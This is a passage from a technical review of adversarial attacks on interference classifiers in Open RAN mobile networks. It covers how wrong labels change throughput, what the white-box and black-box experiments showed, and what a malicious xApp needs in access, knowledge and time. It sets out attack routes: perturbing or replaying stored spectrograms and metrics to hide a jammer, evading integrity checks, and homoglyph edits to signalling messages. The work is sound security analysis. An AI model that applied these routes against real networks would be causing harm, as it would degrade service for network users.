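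BLER in these autoencoder studies is also not directly comparable with BLER in a mobile network. Ho and colleagues simulated blocks of three to six bits, whereas a mobile network's blocks are usually far longer and have an error-correcting code. A system that spread such a code over many autoencoder messages could recover some of the misclassified ones, so even here a misclassification does not necessarily cause the user to lose data.

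## How a wrong label becomes a wrong network decision

The harm from an attack on a classifier depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much service the network's resulting action gives users, so the same error can be harmful in one network but not in another.

### Expected service and accuracy

Suppose the radio channel is in a true condition c, such as clean or jammed, and the classifier outputs a label k. The network responds with an action a(k), and users receive service worth v(c, a(k)). This value can be a throughput or any other measure that matters to users. The expected service is the average over all combinations of condition and label:

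S = Σ_c Σ_k P(c, k) · v(c, a(k))

where P(c, k) is the probability that condition c occurs and the classifier labels it k. Accuracy uses the same probabilities, but adds up only those for correct labels:

accuracy = Σ_c P(c, c)

The formula for S weights each error by its consequences. It does not include accuracy, which counts all errors equally. Confusing two labels that lead to the same action does not change S.

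An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. The base station follows the rule of Chiejina and colleagues, using a fixed high MCS when the label is "clean" and adaptive MCS when it is "jammed". A clean channel delivers 12 Mbps with the fixed MCS and 11 Mbps with adaptive MCS. A jammed channel delivers 1 Mbps with the fixed MCS and 5 Mbps with adaptive MCS. Jamming is present 10% of the time, so a perfect classifier gives an average of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 5 = 11.3 Mbps.

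| Classifier's behaviour | Accuracy | Average throughput | Throughput during jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label correct | 100% | 11.3 Mbps | 5 Mbps |
| Every clean input labelled "jammed" | 10% | 10.4 Mbps | 5 Mbps |
| Every jammed input labelled "clean" | 90% | 10.9 Mbps | 1 Mbps |
| Every label inverted | 0% | 10.0 Mbps | 1 Mbps |
| No classifier, always adaptive MCS | – | 10.4 Mbps | 5 Mbps |

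An attack that reduces the classifier's accuracy from 100% to zero lowers average throughput by only 12%. If the attack makes the classifier mislabel every clean input but no jammed ones, accuracy falls to 10%, yet users get the same service as in a network that has no classifier and always uses adaptive MCS. Mislabelling only the jammed inputs, and all of them, leaves accuracy at 90% and average throughput higher than in the previous case, but it cuts service during jamming by 80%.

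If f is the share of clean inputs labelled "jammed" (false alarms) and m the share of jammed inputs labelled "clean" (misses), the example reduces to

S = 11.3 − 0.9f − 0.4m

accuracy = 1 − 0.9f − 0.1m

A false alarm reduces throughput by 1 Mbps while it lasts, and a miss reduces it by 4 Mbps. False alarms can still reduce total throughput more, because the channel is clean nine times as often as it is jammed. But to cause a false alarm whenever the channel is clean, an attacker would have to alter the classifier's input 90% of the time.

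An attacker who operates the jammer can also change the 10% figure. If jamming is present for a fraction p of the time and the classifier misses all of it, average throughput is 12 − 11p, compared with 11 − 6p for a network that always uses adaptive MCS. The two are equal at p = 0.2, so the network would do better without the classifier if the attacker jams more than a fifth of the time.

The ranking also depends on what users need. A video call that requires 4 Mbps always works if the classifier is perfect or if it labels every clean input "jammed", but fails 10% of the time when the classifier misses the jammer. For this user, even a perfect classifier is no better than always using adaptive MCS.

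### What can absorb a wrong label

The formula treats each decision separately, but a real network keeps measuring the results of its decisions and can correct some of them. Ordinary link adaptation is the first such correction. If a "clean" label only raises the base station's estimate of signal quality, and the base station keeps adjusting that estimate as usual after each success or failure, the error is temporary. If the label makes the estimate 10 dB too high and each failed block lowers it by 1 dB, ten failures in a row undo the mistake. If the label instead sets a fixed MCS, as in the earlier example, failed blocks don't change it.

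Link adaptation is less reliable against a jammer that switches on and off quickly. The phone reports the channel's state at intervals, and the jammer may have switched on or off by the time the base station acts on a report. Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues (2026), in *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks*, tested this with a 5G network emulator and pulses of white noise. During about 230 seconds of jamming, the base station mostly kept the MCS near 27, close to the maximum, even though nearly every block failed for long stretches. By default, the emulator chose the MCS from channel reports. A base station that also corrected its estimate after each failed block might have reacted sooner.

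A wrong label can matter less when adaptation is slow, because the attacker prevents a response that would have helped little. If adaptive MCS delivered only 1.5 Mbps during jamming in the invented example, rather than 5, a miss would reduce throughput by 0.5 Mbps instead of 4.

Retransmission corrects individual failures. If 30% of attempts fail independently and the base station makes up to four attempts, fewer than 1% of blocks are lost, and the average block takes 1.4 attempts. The wrong MCS then wastes capacity and adds delay, but very little data is lost. If 90% of attempts fail, about 66% of blocks are lost even after four attempts. Retransmission can therefore compensate for an MCS that is moderately too high for the channel, but not for one that is far too high. Retransmission also helps a file download more than a remote-controlled machine, for which a late block may be useless.

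A network can also take a majority vote over several labels, such as the last five, before it acts. If an attack flips each label independently with a probability of 30%, the majority is wrong 16% of the time, but at 90% it is wrong 99% of the time. Voting therefore weakens an unreliable attack and makes a reliable one slightly more effective. It protects less than these figures suggest if the errors are related, for instance because the same universal perturbation is present in successive inputs. Voting also delays the response to real interference. If a new label arrives every 0.55 seconds, roughly the duration of the spectrogram loop of Chiejina and colleagues, the majority takes about 1.6 seconds to change because three new labels must agree.

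Fallback rules override the label when the results contradict it. For example, a base station could return to adaptive MCS whenever too many blocks fail, whatever the classifier's output. If the switch took two seconds in the invented example and jamming lasted a minute, average throughput during the jamming would be 4.9 Mbps instead of 1 Mbps, even though the attack would still fully succeed in fooling the classifier.

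### A detector that counts failed blocks

Hoffmann and colleagues built an xApp that detects jamming from failed blocks alone, with no neural network. For each phone, it calculates the BLER over the last N blocks. If this average exceeds a threshold β, the xApp reports jamming and orders the base station to cap the MCS at a safe value, such as 2. The order suspends ordinary link adaptation for a set period, after which the MCS can rise again. The paper doesn't give values for N, β or the length of this period.

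The researchers compared the xApp with default link adaptation in the same jamming scenario and logged 415,972 blocks in each run.

| Attempts a block needed | Default link adaptation | With the xApp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.16% | 94.01% |
| 2 | 20.38% | 4.23% |
| 3 | 11.79% | 1.15% |
| 4 | 5.67% | 0.61% |
| Average | 1.610 | 1.084 |

The xApp reduced the total number of attempts by 33%, from an average of 1.610 to 1.084, and the number of retransmissions by 86%. The paper's abstract instead gives a 67.3% reduction in retransmissions, but that figure matches the share of attempts that remained.

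In the formula's terms, this experiment measures the benefit of a correct decision during jamming. Missing a jammer would return the network to default link adaptation, which averages 0.61 retransmissions per block instead of 0.084. The experiment does not measure lost throughput or the harm from a false alarm, both of which could be substantial because MCS 2 carries less than a tenth as much data per symbol as MCS 27. For the same reason, equal numbers of blocks in the two runs do not mean equal amounts of data. Hoffmann and colleagues accept lower throughput in return for shorter delays, which suits remote control better than downloads.

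The detector also provides no gradient for FGSM or PGD to use, because it only compares a count of failed blocks with a threshold. To stay undetected, a jammer must keep the share of failed blocks below β, which limits the harm it can do. With β = 0.2, it could spoil almost a fifth of the blocks in any window. The threshold can't be much lower, given the usual BLER target of about 10%. An attacker could escape this limit by falsifying the reports of success and failure, but that would require access to the reports rather than a perturbation of the radio signal.

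The detector responds to failures whatever their cause, so it can take the right action even when its label is wrong. In an over-the-air test at the University of Utah's POWDER laboratory, researchers weakened the path between a base station and commercial phones by switching between normal reception and 95 dB of attenuation every 10 milliseconds. The share of failed uplink blocks rose from near zero to about 20%, and the xApp reported jamming. There was no jammer, but a more robust MCS would still have been a sensible response to the failures. The test covered only detection, and the MCS stayed at around 22 or 23 during the disturbance.

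### What can make the harm outlast the error

A brief error can have lasting effects if the action it triggers persists. In a hypothetical example, the block-error detector caps the MCS for five seconds whenever more than 20 of the last 100 blocks fail. At 1,000 blocks per second, a 21-millisecond burst of interference could trigger the cap. The phone would then run at a low data rate for more than 200 times as long as the burst. The attacker would not need to know anything about a model or compute a perturbation. Shortening the cap's duration reduces the damage but exposes the phone to real jamming more often, because errors return each time the MCS rises. In the emulator test, the errors returned as a series of short spikes.

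If the base station holds each decision for ten seconds, an attacker may need to flip only one of the neural classifier's labels every ten seconds. The network could then be in the wrong state most of the time, even if the classifier's average accuracy is high.

Some actions also affect many users. In the invented throughput example, one user loses 2 megabits when a miss lasts half a second. If a wrong label instead leads the network to switch off a cell, and 50 users each lose 2 Mbps for 15 minutes, the total loss is 90,000 megabits, or 45,000 times as much. The real loss would depend on whether neighbouring cells had room for the displaced users, which is more likely at night than during a busy hour.

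Switching off a cell also removes evidence that could reveal the mistake. The cell no longer measures traffic, so the controller has to infer demand from neighbouring cells. Similarly, an incorrectly low MCS reduces throughput, and a classifier that uses throughput as an input may treat the drop as further evidence of interference.

The slower applications, rApps, use historical data from across the network to make long-term decisions, according to Mayhoub and colleagues. An attacker who alters a few seconds of data may have little effect on an hourly average. But an error that does change a decision can affect many cells and last until the next review.

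### What operating networks act on

The MCS loop in the Open RAN experiments needs a near-real-time controller that can control the base station's scheduler, the program that allocates radio resources and chooses the MCS. Hoffmann and colleagues say that such controllers and their xApps run mostly on open-source platforms that implement little of the O-RAN specifications. Few of these platforms support the standard interface for controlling the scheduler. The researchers therefore moved their detector to OCUDU, an open-source base station that accepts MCS commands through its own interface and can report measurements every 500 milliseconds.

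AT&T and Verizon have instead deployed rApps, which act more slowly. In July 2025, an rApp from an outside developer optimised AT&T's live network through Ericsson's automation platform, which AT&T (2025) described as a world first for a third-party application. Verizon announced that year that a controller in its commercial network was running an energy-saving application from Samsung. TelecomTalk reports that this application switches off cells or transmission paths when traffic is low and restores them when demand rises. TelecomTV's *Verizon adds AI smarts with Qualcomm’s RIC* reports average energy savings of 15% in field tests, and up to 35% per sector in quiet periods. Switching off a cell is one of the more consequential actions a network takes automatically, but this application bases the decision on traffic patterns and site conditions rather than a label for a radio signal.

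Verizon is now extending this kind of automation. Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller* reports that a national deployment of Ericsson's controller is due to begin before the end of 2026. The controller's applications work in closed loops, detecting a condition, choosing an action and applying it without waiting for a person, according to TeleSemana's *Verizon planea desplegar el controlador EIC de Ericsson en su red nacional* (2026). Verizon has already used the controller in its commercial network to adjust large antenna arrays and distribute traffic. One field deployment ran autonomously around the clock and raised download throughput by up to 8.9%. ComSoc Techblog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*, an article written with the help of ChatGPT, notes that the companies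 have not disclosed the duration, the baseline or the method of measurement.

The planned applications include one that detects abnormal cells, one that explains the causes and one that optimises the network in response. Together they would link labels to network decisions more closely than energy saving does, because labelling a cell abnormal could directly change its settings. The companies have not published what inputs the applications will use or how much they will automate. Swisscom has worked with Ericsson on similar detectors for cells and uplink transmissions, and said in early 2026 that they were close to full integration into its commercial network. Interference could plausibly make an uplink look abnormal, so these detectors may eventually do part of an interference classifier's job.

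The harm a wrong label could do will depend on the limits that operators set. Blackman (2026), in *Where the agentic world kicks in*, reports that Verizon intends to keep control of goals, outcomes and guardrails as AI systems take more actions. For example, a guardrail against switching off the last cell covering an area would limit the loss from any wrong label.

Neural networks are also beginning to influence the MCS directly. In March 2026, AT&T and Ericsson demonstrated an AI-based link adaptation program on AT&T's frequency bands (AT&T, 2026). T-Mobile has run large commercial trials on live 5G traffic. According to TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation*, a neural network on the base station's own hardware predicted rapidly changing radio conditions and so improved spectral efficiency (the data carried per unit of bandwidth) by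 almost 10%.

Of these deployments, this one is the closest to the loop in the Open RAN experiments, but its neural network predicts radio conditions instead of labelling interference. An attacker would therefore try to make the prediction too high or too low. A small error might change the MCS by one step or not at all, and the ordinary adjustment after block failures could correct it if that adjustment remains in place. The radio attack by Liu and colleagues on a neural network that predicts channels is a closer precedent than the attacks on interference classifiers.

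Classifiers that use raw signals are further from commercial use. Mayhoub and colleagues describe dApps, proposed applications that would run inside the base station and respond within 10 milliseconds. Because dApps would process radio data there, they could use I/Q samples without sending them to a central controller. ATIS, a North American telecommunications standards organisation, has proposed large models trained on I/Q samples and spectrograms for uses including interference detection. ComSoc Techblog notes that these are proposals, not demonstrated commercial capabilities.

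Operators do not publish everything their networks run, so some may use interference classifiers they have not announced. The attack experiments described so far took place in simulations or on researchers' own test equipment, so they do not show whether anyone has attacked such a classifier in an operating network.

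## Attacks on interference classifiers in Open RAN experiments

Two white-box experiments measure how an attack on an interference classifier affects the service users receive. In both, a malicious xApp edits stored data instead of transmitting a perturbation, so the attack can affect traffic only by changing the classifier's labels or by slowing the controller with extra computing. The results depend on how the network responds to each label and on what the researchers compared the attacked network with.

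### A laboratory controller and a simulated network

Sapavath and colleagues ran their classifier as an xApp in a laboratory O-RAN framework, but the 5G network it controlled was a MATLAB simulation. The simulator uploaded images of the received signal to a small web server, which acted as the shared database. The xApp downloaded each image, labelled it and wrote the label back to the server, where the simulator collected it. The malicious xApp altered the images on the server.

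The images were scalograms. Like spectrograms, these show a signal's power by time and frequency, but they use wavelets (short pulses stretched to match different frequencies) instead of windows of fixed length. The classifier was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network designed for photographs.

The researchers trained the classifier separately on two data sets. One was public and contained recordings of a video stream sent by a software-defined radio and mixed with three kinds of interference. The classifier labelled 98.5% of the test images from this set correctly. But the set does not include the strength of the interference in each image, so the researchers could not use it to calculate the effect on a network. They therefore generated 12,000 synthetic images, divided equally between clean signals, chirps (tones that sweep across frequencies) and continuous waves (steady tones).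 The classifier was 99.9% accurate on these.

This near-perfect accuracy is little evidence of how the classifier would perform on signals from a real receiver. The simulation generated each kind of interference from a short sine-wave formula and sampled the signal at ten times its carrier frequency of about 3.5 GHz. That is about 35 billion samples per second, compared with 7.68 million at Chiejina and colleagues' base station.

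These synthetic images are the three-label data on which PGD reduced accuracy to zero at ε = 0.04 and FGSM levelled off at 33%. PGD took 20 steps of size α = 5. If α is on the same scale as ε, each step is far larger than the limit ε, and clipping moves almost every pixel to the edge of its permitted range. PGD then amounts to repeated FGSM from different starting points. If α refers to brightness from 0 to 255, each step is about 0.02, half the limit. PGD could reach the limit in either case.

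### What each wrong label did

The simulated base station had a separate response for each label. It lowered the MCS for a chirp, changed frequency for a continuous wave and did nothing for a clean signal. The six possible errors therefore have different consequences:

| True condition | Labelled "clean" | Labelled "chirp" | Labelled "continuous wave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct: no action | Lower data rate for no benefit | Needless change of frequency |
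| Chirp | No protection | Correct: lower MCS | Change of frequency, which may not escape the sweep |
| Continuous wave | No protection | Lower MCS, but the tone remains | Correct: change of frequency |

Sapavath and colleagues measured the attacks' effects on the network at ε = 0.05. In simulations with 1 to 100 users, average capacity fell under both attacks and fell further under PGD. This fits the accuracy results, in which about a third of the labels were correct under FGSM and none were under PGD. The number of bits lost per symbol also rose under both attacks in simulations with 1 to 50 users.

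Capacity also fell in each of five other scenarios, which ranged from 50 users at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB to 10 users at 5 dB. The number of users and the signal quality changed together, so these scenarios can't show whether the attack does more harm on weak links or in crowded networks.

The paper plots all these results without stating the values, and it does not explain how the simulator calculated capacity. The method matters because capacity in the strict sense, the highest error-free data rate a channel allows, does not depend on the MCS the base station chooses. Chiejina and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the simulation study, list the simulated network among that study's limitations.

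### Why a lower MCS should not lose more bits

Sapavath and colleagues attribute the additional bit losses to the classifier often labelling interference as a chirp under attack. By their account, the base station changed its MCS in response, which led to many more lost bits. But a lower MCS makes errors less likely. An unnecessary switch to one wastes spectral efficiency, according to TU Berlin's textbook chapter *Link Adaptation and AMC*. Such a switch should therefore slow the data down without corrupting more of it.

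Some of the losses may have occurred because the network did not change frequency. When the classifier mistakes a continuous wave for a chirp, the base station stays on the jammed frequency. A lower MCS gives some protection there, but probably less than moving to another frequency would. In that case, the lower MCS would have reduced the losses compared with making no response.

The way the researchers counted lost bits may also be responsible. They do not define "bit losses per symbol", and if the figure includes bits that a symbol could have carried but did not, switching to a lower MCS increases it even when every transmitted bit arrives. A 256QAM symbol carries eight bits and a 32QAM symbol carries five, so switching from the first to the second would count as a loss of three bits per symbol. The paper lists both schemes among the lower-order ones for use against chirps, and does not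 say which scheme the base station normally uses. Separate figures for each true condition and label would distinguish these explanations.

The frequent chirp labels are also consistent with the classifier giving every altered image the same label, which could explain why accuracy under FGSM levelled off at 33%. If that label was "chirp", the base station stayed at a lower MCS throughout the attack. PGD must have worked differently, because it reduced accuracy to zero, which means no real chirp kept its label.

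### A real link with a real jammer

Chiejina and colleagues replaced the simulation with a working radio link. The base station and the single user device ran srsRAN, open-source software for mobile networks, on desktop computers connected to software-defined radios. The uplink, from the device to the base station, used about 5 MHz of spectrum at 2.56 GHz. A third radio acted as a jammer, transmitting a continuous tone on the same frequency.

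The researchers collected 10,000 spectrograms from this link, half of them with the jammer on, and 25,286 sets of KPMs, 10,254 of them during jamming. The KPMs were the uplink's signal quality, throughput, BLER and MCS. At ε = 0.1, the largest value tested, accuracy fell from 98% to zero for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for KPMs.

Chiejina and colleagues then measured how the attacks affected traffic. The user device sent data to the base station for 180 seconds. The jammer was silent for the first 90 seconds and transmitted at a gain of 40 dB, the strongest setting in the training data, for the rest. The researchers compared the link's performance with no attack, with FGSM or PGD at ε = 0.1, and with a classifier hardened by a defence called distillation.

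The paper presents the results as cumulative distributions, curves that show what share of the measurements lies at or below each value. For both the spectrogram and the KPM classifier, throughput was lower and BLER higher under attack than without one. The paper describes the decline as clear but gives no averages, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

This is direct evidence that altering a classifier's input can slow a real radio link. The radios and the jamming schedule were the same in each condition, and the attacker changed only stored data. The effect also appeared within the controller's real time limits, which the simulation did not test.

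The paper omits some details that would strengthen its result. It mentions no repeat runs, although throughput on a radio link varies from run to run. It also doesn't report how many labels changed during the trial or which MCS the base station used, so readers have to infer from the design how the edited data led to slower traffic. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, a later study with the same classifiers and a similar testbed, did plot the MCS. The 40 dB figure is a setting on the jammer's transmitter. It does not give the jammer's strength relative to the user's signal at the base station, which another laboratory would need to reproduce the conditions.

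### The missing run without a classifier

Hiding the jammer from the classifier did harm only because a "clean" label makes the base station use the highest modulation and coding scheme (MCS). Without that rule, the base station could have lowered the MCS by itself.

Commercial 5G systems choose the modulation and coding scheme (MCS) with two control loops, as *LOLLA* (2026) describes. The inner loop measures the ratio of signal to interference plus noise and looks up a suitable MCS in a table. The outer loop then adjusts that choice after each block succeeds or fails. A jammer on the uplink lowers the ratio that the base station measures, so the inner loop can reduce the MCS before many blocks have failed.

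Wiesmayr and colleagues kept BLER near its target on a real 5G testbed without any classifier, using only the reports of success and failure. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025) lists user movement, bursts of traffic and outdated measurements among the conditions that make ordinary link adaptation suboptimal, and Hoffmann and colleagues found it slow to react to a pulsed jammer. But the jammer in this trial transmitted for 90 seconds, which gave link adaptation plenty of time. Adaptive MCS was also the testbed's remedy for jamming, so when the classifier worked correctly, it only allowed link adaptation to operate.

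A fixed MCS is optional in srsRAN too. The vulnerability therefore came from the experiment's design, which let the classifier's output switch off a protection that base stations normally have.

A run with adaptive MCS throughout would have shown how much this choice mattered. The table below applies the hypothetical throughputs from the earlier example to the 180-second trial. A clean channel delivers 12 Mbps at the highest MCS and 11 Mbps with adaptive MCS, while a jammed channel delivers 1 Mbps and 5 Mbps, respectively.

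| Network | First 90 s, no jammer | Last 90 s, jammer on | Average in the example | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, no attack | Highest MCS | Adaptive MCS | 8.5 Mbps | Yes |
| Classifier, every label "clean" | Highest MCS | Highest MCS | 6.5 Mbps | Yes, if the attack was targeted |
| Classifier, every label inverted | Adaptive MCS | Highest MCS | 6.0 Mbps | Yes, if the attack was untargeted |
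| No classifier | Adaptive MCS | Adaptive MCS | 8.0 Mbps | No |

In this example, throughput is 0.5 Mbps higher than with ordinary link adaptation when the classifier works, and 1.5 or 2 Mbps lower when it is attacked. The real values are unknown. If adaptive MCS is almost as fast as the highest MCS on a clean channel, the classifier adds a large risk for a small benefit, and an operator could avoid the attack by removing the classifier. If adaptive MCS is much slower, the classifier may be worth defending. The researchers could easily have compared the two settings on a clean channel, because they had already modified the base station to switch between them.

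Averaging over equal amounts of clean and jammed time also makes the harm look smaller. In the example, making every label "clean" reduces throughput by 80% while the jammer is on, but by only 24% over the whole trial.

A different response to interference could make the classifier more useful, and an attack on it more serious. Chiejina and colleagues suggest changing the carrier frequency or leaving the jammed part of the band unused. Their link was divided into 25 resource blocks, and a pure tone falls within one or two of them. Leaving two blocks empty would take 8% of the band out of use, though a strong tone might also disturb neighbouring blocks. Link adaptation cannot do either, because it sets the data rate and not the frequency. If the classifier missed the jammer, the network would therefore have no other way to select these responses. Sapavath and colleagues tested frequency changes,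 but only in simulation.

### How an attack aimed at one label reached zero accuracy

The accuracy results do not match the attack that Chiejina and colleagues describe, in which the malicious xApp tries to make the classifier label signals as clean even when a jammer is transmitting. Such an attack would leave clean signals correctly labeled. Half of the spectrograms were clean, so if the test data had the same balance, accuracy should not have fallen much below 50%. Of the KPMs, 59% came from clean periods, so accuracy on them should have stayed near 59%.

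The preprint and the published paper both omit a minus sign from the targeted formula, but this does not explain the discrepancy. As printed, the formula pushes every input away from "clean" and towards "interference". Jammed signals would then keep their correct label, and accuracy would again remain well above zero.

| Attack, if it always succeeds | Clean inputs | Jammed inputs | Spectrogram accuracy | KPM accuracy |
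|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the loss for "clean", as the text describes | Right | Wrong | 50% | 59% |
| Raise the loss for "clean", as the formula is printed | Wrong | Right | 50% | 41% |
| Raise the loss for each input's correct label | Wrong | Wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Reported result at ε = 0.1 | – | – | 0% | 3.7% |

The reported figures fit an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for each input's correct label. The paper's PGD formula also describes an untargeted attack, since it has a plus sign and uses the label y instead of a target. The researchers may have used an untargeted attack for the accuracy tests, or targeted the opposite label for each input, which has the same effect when there are only two labels. They may also have calculated accuracy under attack from jammed inputs alone. An accuracy of zero would then mean that the attack hid the jammer every time, which is the outcome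 that matters most for service.

The same uncertainty affects the network trial. An attack aimed at "clean" would have changed almost nothing in the first 90 seconds. An untargeted attack would have caused false alarms then, so the base station would have used adaptive MCS even though the channel could support the highest rate. Some of the lost throughput might therefore have come from false alarms rather than the hidden jammer. Separate distributions for the two halves of the trial would have shown how much each error contributed.

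### Why FGSM did slightly more harm than PGD

PGD did more harm than FGSM in the simulation, but FGSM did slightly more on the testbed. If Chiejina and colleagues are right that PGD's extra steps delayed it, the classifier could have processed some spectrograms before the attacker altered them.

Such a delay would explain why the two experiments disagree. The simulation sets no deadline for the attacker, so PGD's extra steps do not weaken the attack there. In the testbed, those steps took time, and they would have helped little if a single step at ε = 0.1 already changed nearly every label.

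The paper does not report how long either attack took, but its other timings allow a rough estimate. The spectrogram classifier needed 44 milliseconds to label an image. Calculating a gradient typically takes about three times as long as running the network once, so FGSM would take about 0.13 seconds and five steps of PGD about 0.66 seconds. The whole control loop took 0.55 seconds, so PGD would have finished too late for most spectrograms, and its effect on throughput should have been much weaker than FGSM's. The measured difference was small, which suggests that PGD was probably faster than this estimate. That is possible if much of the 44 milliseconds was fixed overhead that the attacker would not have to repeat at every step.

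Delay is a less convincing explanation for the KPM classifier, which took 2.35 milliseconds to produce a label. By the same estimate, five PGD steps would take about 35 milliseconds. If new reports arrived at least half a second apart, as they did when the researchers collected the training data, the attacker had ample time to run those steps between reports.

Chance could also account for the result. At one label per loop, the spectrogram classifier produced about 165 labels while the jammer was on. A few missed alterations could lower PGD's effect slightly, but so could ordinary variation between two runs on a radio link. A record of which spectrograms the attacker altered in time would show whether delay was the cause. The later black-box study found that slow calculations left many spectrograms unaltered, so delay can cause missed alterations, though it may not explain this result.

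### Visible changes and simpler edits

The perturbation limit in the network trial was more than three times the one at which the altered spectrograms already looked different. Visible changes do not necessarily expose the attack, because nobody inspects the images in a control loop that produces about two per second. But they weaken the case for calling the perturbation small. The limit is meant to keep the change from being noticed, and neither experiment included a check on the stored data that would have been easier to pass with a smaller change.

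The size of the change is harder to judge for KPMs because the researchers scaled the metrics before training, so ε = 0.1 does not correspond to a fixed change in decibels or megabits per second. The perturbation can also produce combinations that would rarely occur on a working link, such as good signal quality with many failed blocks.

The KPM attack also requires more access than the small number of metrics suggests. FGSM changes all 60 input values, but an attacker who can alter only the newest report controls four at first. At one report every half second, the attacker would need about seven seconds to control the rest.

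An attacker who can overwrite the database may not need gradients. The malicious xApp could save a spectrogram while the channel is clean and write it back each time the jammer transmits. This requires no knowledge of the classifier's weights and almost no computing time. Because the saved spectrogram is real, the classifier should label it clean about as often as any other clean spectrogram. For the KPM version, the attacker could save and replay a sequence of fifteen normal reports. Neither experiment tested replay or random changes of the same size for comparison, so it is unclear how much more harm FGSM and PGD caused than write access alone would allow.

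## Access, knowledge and time needed inside the network controller

To fool a classifier inside the controller, an attacker needs permission to change the classifier's input, enough knowledge of the model to compute an effective change, and enough time to make that change before the classifier reads the input. Both white-box experiments gave the attacker permission and knowledge. Gajjar and colleagues, in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, also assumed the attacker had permission, but their attacker had to learn about the model by watching it work. They also measured how long the perturbations took to compute.

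### How an xApp could gain write permission

The interference classifier reads its spectrograms through the Shared Data Layer, the interface to the database that xApps share. A malicious xApp must be able to read these spectrograms and write altered versions back. To imitate the classifier, it must also see the classifier's labels. Gajjar and colleagues expect it to get the labels from traffic between the controller and the base station if the access rules are too loose.

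The O-RAN Alliance's security requirements make this difficult. The version that the European standards institute ETSI published in June 2025 sets out how an xApp enters the controller:

1. The developer signs the software package. The operator verifies the signature, tests the package for known vulnerabilities and adds its own signature.
2. When the xApp starts, it presents an initial credential to the controller and proves that it holds a private key.
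3. The controller gives the xApp a unique identifier, and the operator's certificate authority issues a certificate containing that identifier.
4. The xApp presents the certificate when it contacts the controller, which must authenticate and authorise it before it can use the database.

These checks identify an xApp's supplier and expose any tampering after signing, but they can't show what the xApp will do once it runs. If an intruder adds malicious code to the developer's software before the developer signs it, the package passes every check, and the code can stay dormant until after installation. In *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, Riggio (2026) points out that the specifications do not say how deeply an operator must vet an application. Riggio also writes that the specifications do not require signing, but the ETSI text does require it.

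An installed xApp still needs permission to write to the database. Under a guideline in the ETSI text, an xApp should have only the permissions its task requires, so an operator who followed it would refuse write access to an app that only reads spectrograms. The attacker could get around this restriction if the operator had assigned the app too broad a role, or if the database still accepted a default password. Some apps also need write access to do their job, and even the strictest permissions would not prevent them from misusing it. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of an rApp that combines performance figures for other apps and could falsify them.

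*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) lists the precise scoping of app permissions among the gaps in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's guidance. The Alliance has since tightened its rules, and its security update lists least-privilege authorisation and the prevention of data poisoning as mandatory requirements (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026). The operator must still decide which permissions each app needs.

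Rules also help only where the software implements them. In a student research project, Wittemeier (2024) found that the open-source controller code had no encryption or authentication on two of its main interfaces and contained hard-coded passwords. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) cites a study by the Alliance's own security group, which noted that databases, including the shared one, lacked robust authentication and authorisation. Commercial controllers may be better protected than these sources suggest.

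An attacker could therefore plausibly obtain write permission, but no experiment here shows one doing so. Gajjar and colleagues cite security failures at telecom companies, such as a flaw that exposed the locations of Virgin Media O2 customers. None of these failures involved a RAN intelligent controller, and the paper's own experiments start with the malicious app already in place.

An attacker may be able to falsify KPMs without installing an app. Mayhoub and colleagues describe forged messages on the interface between the base station and the controller, and groups of compromised phones that report false measurements. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious cell that misreports its own performance. These routes suit attacks on the KPM classifier better than attacks on spectrograms.

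### When a small perturbation is better than replacing the data

As in the white-box experiments, an attacker with write access could replace each jammed spectrogram with a saved clean one. This needs only the write permission that the perturbation attack already assumes. The attacker may not be able to skip the classifier and command the base station directly, however, because the ETSI requirements call for separate authorisation to send control messages.

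A small perturbation is more useful than replacement if something checks the data and tolerates small differences but not large ones. No experiment has compared the two against the same checks, but their likely results differ:

| Check on the stored data | Saved clean data | Small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Values lie in the valid range | Passes | Passes |
| Record does not repeat an earlier one | Fails, unless the attacker adds a little noise | Passes |
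| Record follows plausibly from the previous one | May fail when the replacement starts | More likely to pass |
| Record agrees with other measurements | May fail | More likely to pass |
| Record has a valid signature without a time stamp | Passes | Fails |
| Record has a valid signature with a time stamp | Fails | Fails |

If records are signed without a time stamp, replacing a record with a saved one works better for an attacker than perturbing it, because the saved record's signature is still valid. The program that creates spectrograms inside the controller would have to sign them.

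ETSI requires the controller to check that data from the base station have valid values and do not arrive too fast. An xApp that edits the data after they arrive avoids this check, and a saved clean spectrogram would pass it anyway. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) adds a stricter check, an LSTM that scores how unusual the reported metrics are over time. Such a detector might flag a sudden switch to saved data, although an attacker could save and replay a whole sequence of reports.

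Replacing a record also affects every other app that uses it. If a second xApp relied on the same throughput reports, frozen figures could make it malfunction and draw attention to the attack. A small change designed for one model, however, might not alter the other app's decisions.

Some attackers control only part of the input. A malicious cell, for example, can report false data about itself but not about its neighbours. The gradient helps such attackers decide which of the values they control to change and in which direction.

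An attacker does not always need gradients to stay unnoticed. The attacker in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* has the same read and write access but alters signalling messages by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Latin "C" with a Cyrillic "С". The message looks unchanged to a person, but software processes it as different text.

The case for perturbations also weakens as they grow, because they become easier to see. The attack on the spectrogram classifier needed ε = 0.5 for its largest effects, a setting that lets each pixel change by up to half its full range. Gajjar and colleagues report an average distance of 0.159 from the original for one universal perturbation at this setting. Their formula defines this distance as the length of the whole perturbation, but the reported values fit an average change per pixel. For example, they report 0.050 for FGSM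 with ε = 0.05, while the formula would give about 11 for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The universal perturbation therefore changes pixels by roughly 16% of their range on average, and Chiejina and colleagues could already see the difference at 3%.

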